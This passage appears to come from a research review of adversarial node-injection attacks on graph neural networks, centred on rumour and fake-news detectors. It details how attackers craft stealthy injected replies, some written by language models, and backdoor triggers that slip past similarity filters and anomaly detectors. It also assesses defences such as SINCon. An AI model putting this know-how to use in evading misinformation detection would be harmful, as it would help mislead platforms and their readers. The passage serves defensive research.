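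The table overstates what a single defence can achieve, because the best defence can differ between columns. On Cora, GNNGuard scored 83.61% without an attack, 83.08% under standard injection and 44.02% under the similarity-preserving attack. RGAT scored 85.74%, 79.28% and 52.60%. A defender would have to choose between them without knowing which attack to expect. Chen and colleagues also used PGD to choose thresholds that worked well on both clean and attacked data, which partly explains why the defences did well against standard injection.

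These attacks were large. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 nodes with 20 links each, equal to 23% of the original number of links. In another experiment, on a Reddit graph with 11.6 million links, the attacker could add only 0.13% more nodes and 0.26% more links. That still allows 30,000 new links, or about 37 for each of the 800 selected targets if they all go to the targets. GNNGuard's accuracy on those targets fell from 94.05% to 92.44% under standard injection, and to 56.44% when the attack preserved similarity.

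Preserving similarity makes the attack somewhat weaker against undefended models, increasingly so as $\lambda$ grows. It can also weaken the attack against defences that don't filter by similarity. RobustGCN, for example, scored 63.53% on Cora under one version of standard injection and 69.83% when the same method preserved similarity. With PGD, the scores hardly differed. Averaged over all 38 models, similarity-preserving attacks did more damage in nearly every comparison and never less, but many of those models filter by similarity.

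Other defences can partly make up for the weakness. Chen and colleagues combined their faster version of GNNGuard with layer normalisation and adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered examples. The combination scored 83.48% on Cora without an attack, 82.53% under standard injection and 77.99% under the similarity-preserving version. The results are therefore strong evidence against using a similarity filter alone, but not against including one in a larger defence. Even alone, GNNGuard averaged about 65% over all the attacks on Cora, compared with 37% for an ordinary, undefended graph convolutional network.

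### When neighbours naturally differ

A similarity filter should work less well if genuine neighbours are often dissimilar, because an injected node is then less likely to stand out. Chen and colleagues tested the Wikipedia graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, in which neighbours usually have different labels. The graphs score 0.26 and 0.23 on a scale where 1 means all linked nodes share a label, compared with 0.81 for Cora.

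The filter still worked. On Chameleon, the best homophily-based defence scored 61.89% both without an attack and under standard injection with PGD, and 52.78% when the attack preserved similarity. On Squirrel, the best such defence scored 37.33% without an attack, 35.66% under standard injection and 33.32% under the similarity-preserving attack, but a model without links scored 32.51%, so there was little accuracy to lose. Preserving similarity also made the attack weaker on average on Chameleon, where mean accuracy across all the models tested was 38.00% under the similarity-preserving PGD attack and 33.24% under the standard one.

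These graphs are a weaker test than they appear, because neighbouring nodes differ in label but not much in features. By the formula above, the average homophily is 0.62 on Chameleon and 0.58 on Squirrel, about the same as Cora's 0.59. A filter that compares features can therefore work normally, whatever the labels are.

Computers is a better test because its average homophily is only 0.31. Standard injection lowered the best defence's score there by more than eight points, compared with less than three on Cora and Arxiv and almost none on Citeseer, where homophily is highest. These results are consistent with low natural similarity making filtering harder, but four graphs are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since they also differ in size, number of classes and attack budget.

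Similarity can also help detect attacks on social networks. On LastFMAsia, it was better than LEO at detecting the false friendships added by PGD. These linked existing users with different musical tastes, so a similarity filter may not catch an attacker who can choose which users to link to a story.

### Real users in retweet trees

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, tested node injection on two collections of fake and genuine news. Politifact has 314 stories about politics, and gossipcop has 5,464 about celebrities. Each story has a retweet tree, with the news item at the root and the users who shared it below. The trees average 131 nodes in politifact and 58 in gossipcop.

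Their attacker takes users from the trees of other stories and adds them to the tree under attack, as if they had shared that story too. It doesn't invent any features. The result of each addition is still a valid retweet tree, with the original links in place. The attack resembles the one by Wang and colleagues, in which accounts with a suitable history share a story.

The targets were mostly graph transformers, which use the graph's structure but can also pass information directly between any two nodes. With a budget of 10% of the links, or about six added users in an average gossipcop tree, Graphormer's accuracy fell from 98% to about 38% on gossipcop, and GRIT's fell from 98% to 34.5% on politifact. Robustness varied widely, and a third model, SAN, stayed close to 90% accurate on gossipcop. Each figure comes from 50 test trees, so differences of a few points mean little.

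Foth and colleagues then applied the homophily formula to the nodes in the training trees, the original test trees and the trees attacked with budgets of 5% and 25%. They found no marked shift towards lower values. On gossipcop, larger attacks raised the overall homophily for most models, perhaps because the users in these trees are already very similar and more links average their features further. No attacked test tree had a lower homophily score than the training trees. They conclude that a threshold taken from the training data would not stop the attack. They infer this from the distributions and did not test the filter.

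This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which concerns features that an attacker optimises without restriction, but it does show that injection doesn't always lower homophily. Ordinary injection becomes conspicuous because the attacker pushes the new features to extremes. An attacker who adds real users can only choose among existing features, but can still do serious damage by choosing well.

A high cosine can also hide the few differences that matter to a detector. Suppose each user has 100 features, all either 1 or −1, and the detector uses only two of them. Two users who differ on just those two features have a cosine of 0.96, so a filter would treat them as almost identical even though they differ on everything the detector uses. Foth and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, which is that the homophily measure doesn't capture the differences their models use to recognise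 fake news.

The experiment favours the attacker, who has full knowledge of the model and can choose among the users in all the other trees. A real attacker would have to persuade suitable people to share the story, take over their accounts, or build up accounts with similar histories. But some of the damage required little skill in choosing users. On gossipcop, a baseline that selected them without gradients still reduced Graphormer's accuracy to 61.5%.

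Adversarial training helped more than a filter probably could, judging by the homophily results. When Foth and colleagues trained Graphormer on attacked trees as well, it became much more robust on both collections and clearly outperformed a graph convolutional network trained the same way, which gained little. This training doesn't require the added users to look unusual, but it takes far more computation, and the defender has to decide in advance which attacks to include.

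## Injected replies that read as genuine

Foth and colleagues added real users to retweet trees, so the added features necessarily looked natural. An attacker has more freedom in a reply tree, because anyone can post a new message with any text. Such a message can be plausible in four ways, and being plausible in one way is only weak evidence that it is plausible in the others.

### Four ways for a reply to be plausible

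- The reply has a valid place in the tree. It answers exactly one message, and that message is older.
- It has a natural feature vector, the list of numbers that the detector reads. The numbers follow the same patterns as those of genuine messages.
- Its text is fluent and on topic.
- Its author is believable, with an account whose age and history fit an ordinary user.

Suppose the source post s reads "Tap water in Northfield is poisoned after the flood", and the detector's features record which words occur, excluding common ones such as "in" and "the". This leaves five words in s. The cosine similarity between s and a reply is the number of remaining words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their remaining word counts. The table compares five possible direct replies to s.

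| Injected reply | Account | Valid place | Similarity to s | Readable and on topic | Believable author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the tap water in Northfield poisoned?" | Ten years old | Yes | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| The same question | Opened an hour ago | Yes | 0.89 | Yes | No |
| "The council tested the wells this morning and found nothing" | Ten years old | Yes | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| "flood poisoned tap Northfield water" | Ten years old | Yes | 1 | No | Yes |
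| Numbers optimised by an attacker, with no text | None | Yes | Any value the attacker chooses | No text to read | No |

A defence that removes dissimilar replies would cut the message about the council, the most useful one in the table, and keep the scrambled words. Features from a modern language model would narrow the gap, because they represent related words like "wells" and "water" with similar numbers. All five replies pass the structural test.

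### From generated comments to language models

Attackers could generate comments before today's language models existed. In 2020, Le, Wang and Lee presented MALCOM, which generated malicious comments to mislead neural fake-news detectors. Jin and colleagues, in their study of backdoor attacks on rumour detectors, place it in the same line of work as PETGEN (2021). PETGEN generated text that imitated the behaviour of malicious users to attack a detector that reads sequences of posts.

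Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, used a large language model to write replies and injected them into reply trees. They argue that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that the attacker can alter other users' data, has full access to the detector, or can choose a suitable stand-in model. They tested their attack, HMIA-LLM, on three rumour datasets and four detectors, and compared it with three other attacks. They report that it was effective.

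An attacker can also use a language model to reword the rumour itself. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) does this with a limited number of queries to the classifier. The method's advantage was clearest on long texts such as news articles, which have too many possible changes to try them all. Rewording doesn't change the reply tree, so it tests only the part of a detector that processes the post's text.

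Zhang and colleagues used HMIA-LLM to test their defence, SINCon, and their description of the attack shows what a defender could look for. The injected replies stay on the same broad topic as the source post but differ from it as much as possible in meaning. In the experiments, their cosine similarity to the post could be at most 0.35. The attack places them under the message with the highest influence score, which depends on how many links a message and its neighbours have. In the example tree that message is s, so the injected replies would be unanswered direct replies, the most common kind in real trees.

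A human reader would therefore see an ordinary, on-topic reply, while the detector would receive numbers unlike those of the source post. This suggests that a similarity test might catch replies that a moderator would let through.

### Would a similarity test catch them?

Zhang and colleagues did not try such a test. One reason to expect it to work is that genuine messages in the same tree tend to be similar. Jin and colleagues found that the average similarity between messages was very high in most Twitter15 and Twitter16 trees. A reply limited to a similarity of 0.35 could stand out in those trees.

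But a tree's average hides the variation between single replies, and the meaning of 0.35 depends on the features. With the word features of the Northfield example, if a source post has twelve words that count, a reply has four, and they share two, their similarity is only 0.29. The reply would fall below the limit even though half of its words come from the source post. Jokes, thanks and short objections would often score lower.

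In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of network. They injected machine-written text into two graphs of Amazon products, where links join items that customers often buy or view together. One graph contains history books with long descriptions, and the other fitness products whose titles average about 22 words. Their method, ATAG-LLM, has a language model write several candidate texts within the right topic and category. It then keeps the one least similar to the target and the target's most important neighbours.

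They attacked an ordinary graph convolutional network and Chen and colleagues' faster version of GNNGuard, which ignores dissimilar neighbours. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after the attacker injected 20 nodes, each with a single link.

| Injected content | Books, no filter | Books, similarity filter | Fitness, no filter | Fitness, similarity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised features without text (TDGIA) | 42.7% | 17.1% | 41.3% | 5.9% |
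| Machine-written text on the topic, not selected | 36.7% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.5% |
| Machine-written text selected for low similarity (ATAG-LLM) | 36.2% | 51.2% | 91.1% | 93.9% |

The filter worked well against optimised features but failed against readable text, even text that nobody had selected for low similarity. Two smaller tests by Lyu and colleagues suggest why. When they injected random features, the attack became much weaker once the similarity fell below a certain value, as expected from the filter's design. When they copied text from existing products, the least similar texts did the most damage, with or without the filter. Natural text apparently seldom falls below the filter's threshold, perhaps because the language model computes fairly similar features for all ordinary product descriptions.

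These results suggest that a standard similarity filter wouldn't stop the replies in HMIA-LLM, but they don't prove it. Twenty new neighbours is more than the average product has in either graph, so the attacks were large. A defender of reply trees could also choose a stricter threshold, though it would discard more genuine replies. To test whether a filter would work, someone would need to compare the similarities of injected and genuine replies in the same trees, using the detector's own features.

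### Making every message count about equally

SINCon trains the rumour detector so that no small group of messages has much more influence on the verdict than any other. An attacker then gains less from placing replies under the busiest message, even though SINCon doesn't identify the injected replies.

During training, Zhang and colleagues rank the messages in each tree by influence score. They mask the top 10% in one copy of the tree and the bottom 10% in another. In an average Weibo tree, each copy loses about 82 of 816 messages. The detector learns to give both copies and the original nearly the same pooled summary.

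A simplified version of the training objective for a tree $G$ is

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(G) + \alpha_1\big[L_{\text{class}}(G^{\text{high}}) + L_{\text{class}}(G^{\text{low}})\big] + \alpha_2\, L_{\text{con}}(G)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong verdicts, and $G^{\text{high}}$ and $G^{\text{low}}$ are the two masked copies. The last term, a contrastive loss, is

$$L_{\text{con}}(G) = -\log \frac{S(G^{\text{high}}, G^{\text{low}}) + S(G, G^{\text{low}}) + S(G, G^{\text{high}})}{\text{total } S \text{ between } G \text{ and other trees}}$$

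$S$ grows with the cosine similarity between two summaries. The numerator rewards the detector for treating the three versions alike, while the denominator keeps it from giving every tree the same summary. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are between 0.00001 and 0.01.

The test used three GNN-based detectors, BiGCN, GACL and GARD. GACL uses contrastive and adversarial training to resist noise and attacks, and GARD learns how meaning changes as a conversation develops. The attacker could add up to 50 replies to each tree and stopped once the detector classified the rumour as a non-rumour. The table gives each detector's accuracy when the attacker had prepared the replies against a detector of the same type.

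| Detector and dataset | No attack | Attack | No attack, with SINCon | Attack, with SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN, Twitter | 89.79% | 76.04% | 90.21% | 88.33% |
| GACL, Twitter | 87.50% | 53.54% | 85.83% | 82.50% |
| GARD, Twitter | 89.17% | 68.54% | 87.92% | 77.08% |
| BiGCN, Weibo | 91.37% | 64.57% | 90.89% | 86.97% |
| GACL, Weibo | 92.00% | 49.31% | 90.41% | 85.43% |
| GARD, Weibo | 93.06% | 71.88% | 91.68% | 82.31% |

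GACL on Weibo had the largest loss, despite its adversarial training. The attack changes only rumours, which make up about half of the Weibo trees. If the 49.31% covers all test trees, and GACL was equally accurate on both classes before the attack, it detected only about 6% of the rumours afterwards. On the same assumptions, it detected about 80% with SINCon.

The attacker doesn't need to know which detector a platform uses. Replies prepared against GARD lowered GACL's accuracy on Weibo to 49.95% and BiGCN's to 56.46%. With the SINCon defence, the two detectors scored 77.97% and 79.69%. But some combinations did little harm. Even without SINCon, replies prepared against BiGCN lowered GARD's accuracy on Weibo by less than two percentage points.

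Across all 18 comparisons, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean data by an average of about 1.4 points. The largest drop in the full results was 2.7 points, although Zhang and colleagues state a maximum of 2.55. Clean accuracy rose slightly in one comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also tried masking messages at random. On Weibo, this raised BiGCN's accuracy under attack from 64.57% to 80.19%, about 70% of SINCon's improvement. But accuracy without an attack fell to 84.27%, compared with 90.89% for SINCon. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from training on incomplete trees, while choosing which messages to mask by their influence seems mainly to preserve accuracy when there is no attack.

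Even a detector that weighted every message equally would remain vulnerable in small trees, where 50 injected replies can far outnumber the genuine ones. This matters for early detection because every large tree starts small. The Weibo conversations in the dataset last 103 days on average, but a platform would want a result within hours.

The attack was also not adapted to SINCon. It still targeted messages with many links, although the defence had reduced the benefit of doing so. An adaptive attacker might spread replies across the tree or choose their content differently. Zhang and colleagues call for tests against other types of attack.

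The text came from gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer, much stronger models could probably write more varied and convincing replies within the same similarity limit. It is less clear whether those replies would mislead the detector more often, since it responds to features and not to how convincing a reply is. SINCon leaves every injected reply online, where it can still mislead people who read the thread.

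### Features that no text produces

HMIA-LLM's replies are actual messages. Many other injection attacks optimise only the feature vector, and it may be impossible to write a text with those features. For example, if a detector's features record whether each word occurs, every value must be 0 or 1. But in the proof by Chen and colleagues that injection can match the effect of added links, the injected node is a copy of a real one with its features multiplied by 0.48, and no message could produce those values.

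Features from language models have a similar problem that is harder to see. Any text produces a vector, but texts occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the text encoder GTR, which always produces vectors of length 1. An attacker who limits each number in the vector separately, as many papers do, can choose vectors of other lengths. Even among vectors of length 1, most don't correspond to readable text.

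Lei and colleagues measured how much this weakens injection attacks on citation networks, where the new nodes represent papers. They first optimised feature vectors of length 1 and used an inversion model to turn them into text. In earlier work, this model had recovered 66% of ordinary texts averaging 16 tokens (words or parts of words). On Cora, however, the text it produced had an average similarity of only 0.14 to the intended features. Similarity rose to 0.67 when the attack also kept the injected features close to those of genuine papers, as in the similarity-preserving attack by Chen and colleagues, but the text was still incoherent.

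In a second approach, a language model wrote fluent papers meant to be unlike their neighbours, unrelated to the whole field, or a mixture of several classes. The table gives the lowest accuracy of an ordinary graph convolutional network under each approach.

| Graph | No attack | Optimised features | Features turned into text | Fluent text from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.19% | 31.14% | 65.77% | 80.78% |
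| PubMed | 87.91% | 38.32% | 58.56% | 75.41% |

The attack was much weaker when it had to use actual text, and weaker still when that text had to be fluent. On Cora, the loss of accuracy fell from 56 percentage points to six. Results from attacks that only optimise features can therefore greatly overstate what someone could do by posting messages.

Their third approach came closer to combining strength with readability. The attacker decides which words a text should contain and avoid, and a language model writes a text to match. This works with features that record words, because any text with the right words has exactly the intended features. It also gets past a similarity filter easily. If the target contains $k$ recorded words, the injected text may use $m$, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above $c$, the largest number of words from other classes is

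$$b_{\max} = \max\big(\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \rfloor,\, 0\big)$$

With $k = m = 20$ and $c = 0.12$, this gives 17, so the injected text needs to share only three words with its target, and the other 17 can all point to the wrong class. The co-occurrence test that Zügner and colleagues proposed would not help much either. Lei and colleagues left it out because so many pairs of words occur together somewhere in the data that the test rejected little.

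Readability set a stronger limit. As the attacker demanded more words, the language model included a smaller share of them. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack was strongest when it specified about 10% of the 500 recorded words, and weakened beyond that. Those 50 words can fit in an abstract of normal length, but hardly in a normal reply. Attacks can also work with short texts, though. The attack by Lyu and colleagues was most successful on the fitness products, where it had to fit its text into a short title.

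A defender can weaken the word-based attack by changing how the detector computes its features. On Cora, two versions of the attack lowered accuracy from 86.48% to about 48% when the detector used words as features. When the detector processed the same injected texts with GTR, accuracy fell from 87.19% to about 78%. Attackers on social media don't know how a platform computes its features, so tests that give both sides the same features favour the attacker.

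Lei and colleagues also tried replacing the GNN with a language model that read each paper and some of its neighbours. On Cora, without any labelled examples, it classified 78.64% of papers correctly before the word-based attack and 74.81% afterwards. When it ignored the neighbours, no injection could affect it, but its accuracy was only 67.90%. Ignoring replies would probably reduce a rumour detector's accuracy more, because much of its evidence comes from them.

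### Natural features that still do harm

An attacker can avoid unnatural features by copying the features of real nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) does this in a poisoning attack on GNNs that use features from language models. For each injected node, the attack chooses a class and takes the features of a real node in that class. It then searches for a harmful combination of class and links by querying the target model.

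Injecting 5% more nodes lowered one model's accuracy on Cora from 80.95% to 62.02%, while the best of three attacks that altered the text of all existing nodes lowered it only to 74.36%. So the placement of ordinary content can matter more than strange wording. Ma and colleagues say that the copied features and the small number of new nodes make the attack hard to notice, but they didn't test it against a detector of injected nodes or write any text for the new nodes. Their graphs also contain papers, products and Wikipedia pages, not conversations.

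In the backdoor study by Jin and colleagues, copied features were almost useless. A backdoor attack poisons the training data so that a detector assigns a chosen class whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, is present, but works normally otherwise. The triggers in this study were injected replies with optimised features. The attacker added them to 5% of the training trees outside the chosen class and relabelled those trees as that class. At test time, the attacker could add replies equal to 20% of a tree's messages, or about 50 in an average Twitter16 tree.

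The attack changed the verdict in more than 99% of cases against a graph convolutional network on all three Twitter datasets. The network's accuracy on clean trees fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. When the researchers instead copied the features of random messages from the same tree, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time.

This is consistent with GRAPHTEXTACK. A backdoor needs a recognisable pattern that the detector can connect to a verdict, and random copies of genuine messages provide none. GRAPHTEXTACK, by contrast, searches for harmful combinations, and the attacker in the experiments by Foth and colleagues chose which real users to add. Natural features can do harm, but only if an attacker chooses them carefully.

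Jin and colleagues also required each injected reply to resemble the message it answers, whereas HMIA-LLM requires its replies to differ from the source post. A filter for dissimilar replies might catch HMIA-LLM but should miss the backdoor. The backdoor succeeded in at least 99.5% of cases on each dataset against EBGCN, a rumour detector that estimates how reliable each reply link is. It succeeded less often against a GNN that learns how much attention to give each neighbour, at 68% on Twitter16 and 86% on Twitter15. Jin and colleagues think this is because the model gives little weight to replies at the edge of the tree.

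Nobody could yet post these triggers, because they are lists of numbers. Jin and colleagues leave testing whether coherent replies could have the same effect to future work, and the results on citation networks suggest that the attack could lose much of its strength. The attacker would also need to change labels in the training data, which an ordinary user can't do.

### Can defenders recognise machine-written replies?

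If a language model wrote the replies, a defender could look for signs of machine-written text instead of unusual features. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. A defender can use high perplexity to detect the incoherent text that Lei and colleagues obtained by inversion. A fluent reply from a language model has low perplexity, but so do many things people write, such as "thanks for sharing this".

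The injection experiments do not measure how well such detectors would work in 2026. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues ran one on their generated text, and success against the 2023 model in SINCon's tests would be weak evidence of success against newer models. However, there is reason to expect poor results on single replies, because a short text contains little statistical evidence.

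Suppose each word gives a small, independent piece of evidence about whether a machine wrote the text. The gap between the average scores of human and machine texts then grows in proportion to the number of words $n$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}(n) = \Phi(c\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and $c$ reflects how much evidence each word provides. For a very good detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on texts of 400 words, $c$ is about 0.116. The same detector would do much worse on short texts.

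| Length of text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 400 words | 0.99 |
| 100 words | 0.88 |
| 20 words | 0.70 |
| 10 words | 0.64 |

In an average Weibo tree with 50 injected replies and about 20 words per message, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages would catch 18% of the injected ones, so the defender would flag nine injected replies and 41 genuine messages. These figures are only illustrative, because real words are not independent and real detectors may use better evidence than this model includes.

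The result would also be hard to act on. People use language models to translate or polish what they want to say, so a machine-written reply may express a real user's opinion. An attacker can also write replies by hand or edit the generated ones. Asking moderators to judge each reply is unlikely to help much. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which readers often could not tell machine-written text from human writing.

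A defender could recognise machine-written replies much more reliably as a group than individually. Fifty replies of 20 words contain 1,000 words, and the formula gives an AUROC above 0.999 for a text of that length. The defender would need other evidence, such as the accounts' history or the timing of their posts, to tell which replies belong together.

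## What stealth costs the attacker

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to give up some options, such as the most harmful features or unreadable text. How much this weakens the attack depends on what the defender checks.

### The best attack under a constraint

Let $A$ be the set of all attacks within the budget, $S$ the subset that also satisfies a stealth rule, and $f(a)$ the damage that attack $a$ does to an undefended model. Then

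$$\max_{a \in S} f(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

because every attack in $S$ is also in $A$. A stealth rule can therefore never improve the best attack on an undefended model. At best it costs nothing, which happens when one of the strongest attacks already satisfies the rule.

A defended model first removes whatever its test flags. If $D(a)$ is what remains of attack $a$, the damage is $f(D(a))$. The model may remove almost all of an attack designed without regard to the defence, but leave a weaker attack from the stealthy set $S$ intact. Adding a stealth rule can therefore increase the damage.

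But the same inequality holds for $f(D(a))$. An attacker who knew the defence exactly could maximise the surviving damage directly, without a separate stealth rule. A stealth rule is a guess about what the defence will remove, so it helps only if the guess is roughly right.

Suppose a target and its three neighbours all have the features (1, 0). The model changes the target's label when the mean of the first feature over the target and its neighbours falls below 0.75. The defence removes any neighbour whose cosine similarity to the target is 0 or less.

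| Injected nodes | Mean without the defence | Mean with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One with (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.68, label changes | 1.00 |
| One with (0.2, 0.98) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Two with (0.2, 0.98) | 0.73, label changes | 0.73, label changes |

Here the attacker needs one more node to evade the defence. A single node can't both evade it and change the label, because any node that passes the defence must have a positive first feature, which keeps the mean above 0.8.

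The attacker needs more injected nodes as the defender's threshold rises. If each injected node has a first feature of $x$, the attack takes more than $1/(0.75 - x)$ nodes. When all feature vectors have unit length, $x$ equals the cosine similarity, so $x$ has to exceed the threshold for the nodes to avoid detection.

| Defence removes similarities up to | Injected nodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
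| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 21 |
| 0.75 | No number is enough |

Well before the attack becomes impossible, it becomes obvious to anyone who counts links, because a node goes from three neighbours to 24. A strict threshold removes no genuine links in this example only because the genuine neighbours are identical to the target. With real accounts, a threshold of 0.7 could cut many of them.

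### When stealth seems to strengthen an attack

The results of *JANUS* seem to contradict the inequality. Its generator creates new nodes and links and learns by trial and error which ones mislead the model. Training keeps the new nodes' features close to those of well-connected genuine nodes near the target. It also pits the generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell altered graphs from genuine ones.

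On the Citeseer citation network, the attack made an undefended graph convolutional network misclassify 66.9% of targets. The rate was 43.2% without either stealth component. *JANUS* concludes that stealth makes the attack more effective and is "not a trade-off against efficacy".

The inequality, however, applies to the best possible attack, whereas experiments report only the best one that a search found. Removing the stealth components didn't restrict the generator, so the stronger attack was still available and the search missed it. In the paper's own comparison, an older attack that also learned by trial and error reached 50.3% on Citeseer, which suggests that this search was weak. The stealth components apparently steered the generator towards better attacks, which is useful to an attacker but doesn't show that the best possible attack stays as strong when it must also be stealthy.

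Other published attacks also fall short of the best possible one. Most choose links using gradients, which estimate the effect of changing one link at a time, although two changes together can have the opposite effect. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a population of candidate attacks, combines the most damaging ones and adds random changes. On average, it caused an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% compared with the best earlier attack. It kept improving with more computing power, while the leading gradient method hardly improved.

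The measured difference in performance between stealthy and ordinary attacks depends on both the stealth constraint and how well each attack was optimised. If a paper compares a carefully optimised stealthy attack with a poorly optimised ordinary one, the result will understate how much stealth hinders the attacker.

### Three ways to make injected nodes look natural

Two methods besides *JANUS* show how much damage an attacker can do with natural-looking nodes. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced CANA, which can be added to existing injection attacks. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced QUGIA, which builds each new node from the target's features.

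| Method | What it tries to preserve | Tests it faced | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANA | Features and links around each new node | Five anomaly detectors, GNNGuard, adversarial training | About 99% of targets without CANA or a detector, 55–57% with both (G-NIA attack, product graph) |
| JANUS | Nearby features and the graph's overall structure | One anomaly detector, GNNGuard, adversarial training | 66.9% of targets without a defence, 56.7% against GNNGuard (Citeseer) |
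| QUGIA | Similarity to the target and its neighbours | Three similarity filters | 18.5 points of damage without a defence, 18.2 with one (Cora) |

CANA also uses a discriminator, which compares everything within two links of an injected node with the same surroundings of a genuine one. The attack and the discriminator are trained in turns, so the injected nodes become harder to tell from genuine ones. A further term keeps the injected nodes different from each other, since near-copies would look unnatural.

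Tao and colleagues added CANA, a camouflage method, to G-NIA, an attack that made a model misclassify about 99% of targets in a graph of Amazon products. Anomaly detectors caught 98% of G-NIA's nodes on average. Once the detectors had removed these nodes, the error rate was between 21% and 25%, no higher than without an attack. With CANA, it was 55% to 57%. The camouflaged attack therefore still worked after detection, but its error rate was more than 40 percentage points below G-NIA's original 99%. Some of this loss comes from less harmful features and some from nodes that the detectors still caught, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

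The results on a graph of 10,004 Reddit posts show how specific stealth is. Each post's label is the community where it appeared. The attacker chose 20% of the posts as targets and injected an equal number of new nodes, each with up to seven links. The table gives the share of targets misclassified when the attacker used PGD to set the features. "Similarity-preserving" again refers to the method by Chen and colleagues.

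| Defence | No attack | Standard injection | Similarity-preserving | With CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPOD (flags improbably extreme values) | 9.3% | 9.7% | 13.5% | 45.3% |
| Isolation Forest (flags points that are easy to separate from the rest) | 9.2% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial training (FLAG) | 8.1% | 18.0% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| GNNGuard | 17.6% | 24.8% | 52.2% | 34.8% |

Preserving similarity worked best against GNNGuard, which filters by similarity, but hardly helped against the anomaly detectors. CANA had the opposite strengths. An attacker who prepares for the wrong defense can therefore lose most of the benefit of stealth.

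Too much camouflage also weakens the attack. As Tao and colleagues raised the weight on camouflage from 0.1 to 5 on the product graph, the injected nodes became steadily harder to distinguish, but the attack did the most damage at 0.5 and was clearly weaker at 5. Adding CANA to G-NIA also increased the training time from about one hour to a little over three on a single graphics processor, a minor drawback.

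There is less evidence that *JANUS* is hard to detect. In a test of one detector on one graph, Isolation Forest scored an AUROC of 0.48 against it on the product graph, no better than chance, compared with 0.90 against an older similarity-preserving attack. The paper also reports how close each injected node is to the most similar genuine one. Going by the formula in the paper, the feature part of the training minimises nearly the same distance, so a good score is unsurprising.

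QUGIA starts with a copy of the target's features and sets a fixed number of them to the opposite extreme of the allowed range. It queries the model to find which changes bring the model closer to an error, and keeps those. It links the new node to the target and to some of the target's neighbours, which also tend to resemble the target.

Liu and colleagues compared QUGIA with older attacks on undefended models and on models that filter neighbours by similarity. The table gives accuracy on Cora after the attacker injected 5% more nodes. The figures seem to be relative to accuracy without an attack, since small attacks leave them close to 100%.

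| Attack | Undefended models | Models with a similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 89.9% | 98.4% |
| TDGIA, similarity-preserving | 92.9% | 90.9% |
| QUGIA | 81.5% | 81.8% |

For TDGIA, preserving similarity reduced the damage on undefended models from 10.1 to 7.1 points but increased it on defended models from 1.6 to 9.1 points, which is the trade-off in the inequality. QUGIA did about the same damage to defended and undefended models, so a similarity filter gave almost no protection.

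All three defences in this test check for the same thing. QUGIA's injected nodes have several features at their minimum or maximum values, which an anomaly detector might flag. On one version of Citeseer, the attack also lowered the similarity of some nodes from about 0.9 to about 0.7. Liu and colleagues think that homophily-based defences are unlikely to detect this shift, but a test that compares the whole distribution with earlier data might detect it.

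An attacker who tests changes on a social platform may also have to post something for each query and see how the platform reacts, which gives the defender more to examine. Published stealth rules seldom take this into account. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) limits the number of queries, but its stealth rules only set budgets for nodes, links and features and forbid links between injected nodes. The attack injects only one node, so it can't break the rule against such links.

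### Is stealth nearly free?

An attacker gives up little to avoid detection when the test measures something that has little to do with the damage. In the two-feature example, the label depends only on the first feature. A defender who flagged unusual values of the second would not hinder the attacker, because a node with (−1, 0) would pass the test and change the label.

Tests of the degree distribution have much the same weakness. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) left such a test out of their experiments in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, citing earlier work that found it had a negligible effect on attack strength. They regard it as a weak extra defence. The adaptive attacks by Jo and colleagues support this view, since they evaded such tests with almost no loss of attack strength.

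Avoiding detection makes an attack much less effective when the test restricts the same properties that do the damage. The similarity filter in the example does this, because the first feature determines both the similarity and the label. Experiments by Lei and colleagues showed that requiring readable text can have a similar effect.

The claim that attackers lose almost no effectiveness by being stealthy is therefore convincing for whole-graph statistics and some similarity filters, but not in general. CANA did much less damage when detectors were used than G-NIA did when they weren't, even though the detectors were standard ones that nobody had adapted to CANA. There is less evidence for the opposite claim, that evading a good detector makes an attack much less effective, because few experiments test a strong detector against an attacker who fully adapts to it.

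Using several tests should raise the cost. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the attacks that pass two different tests, then

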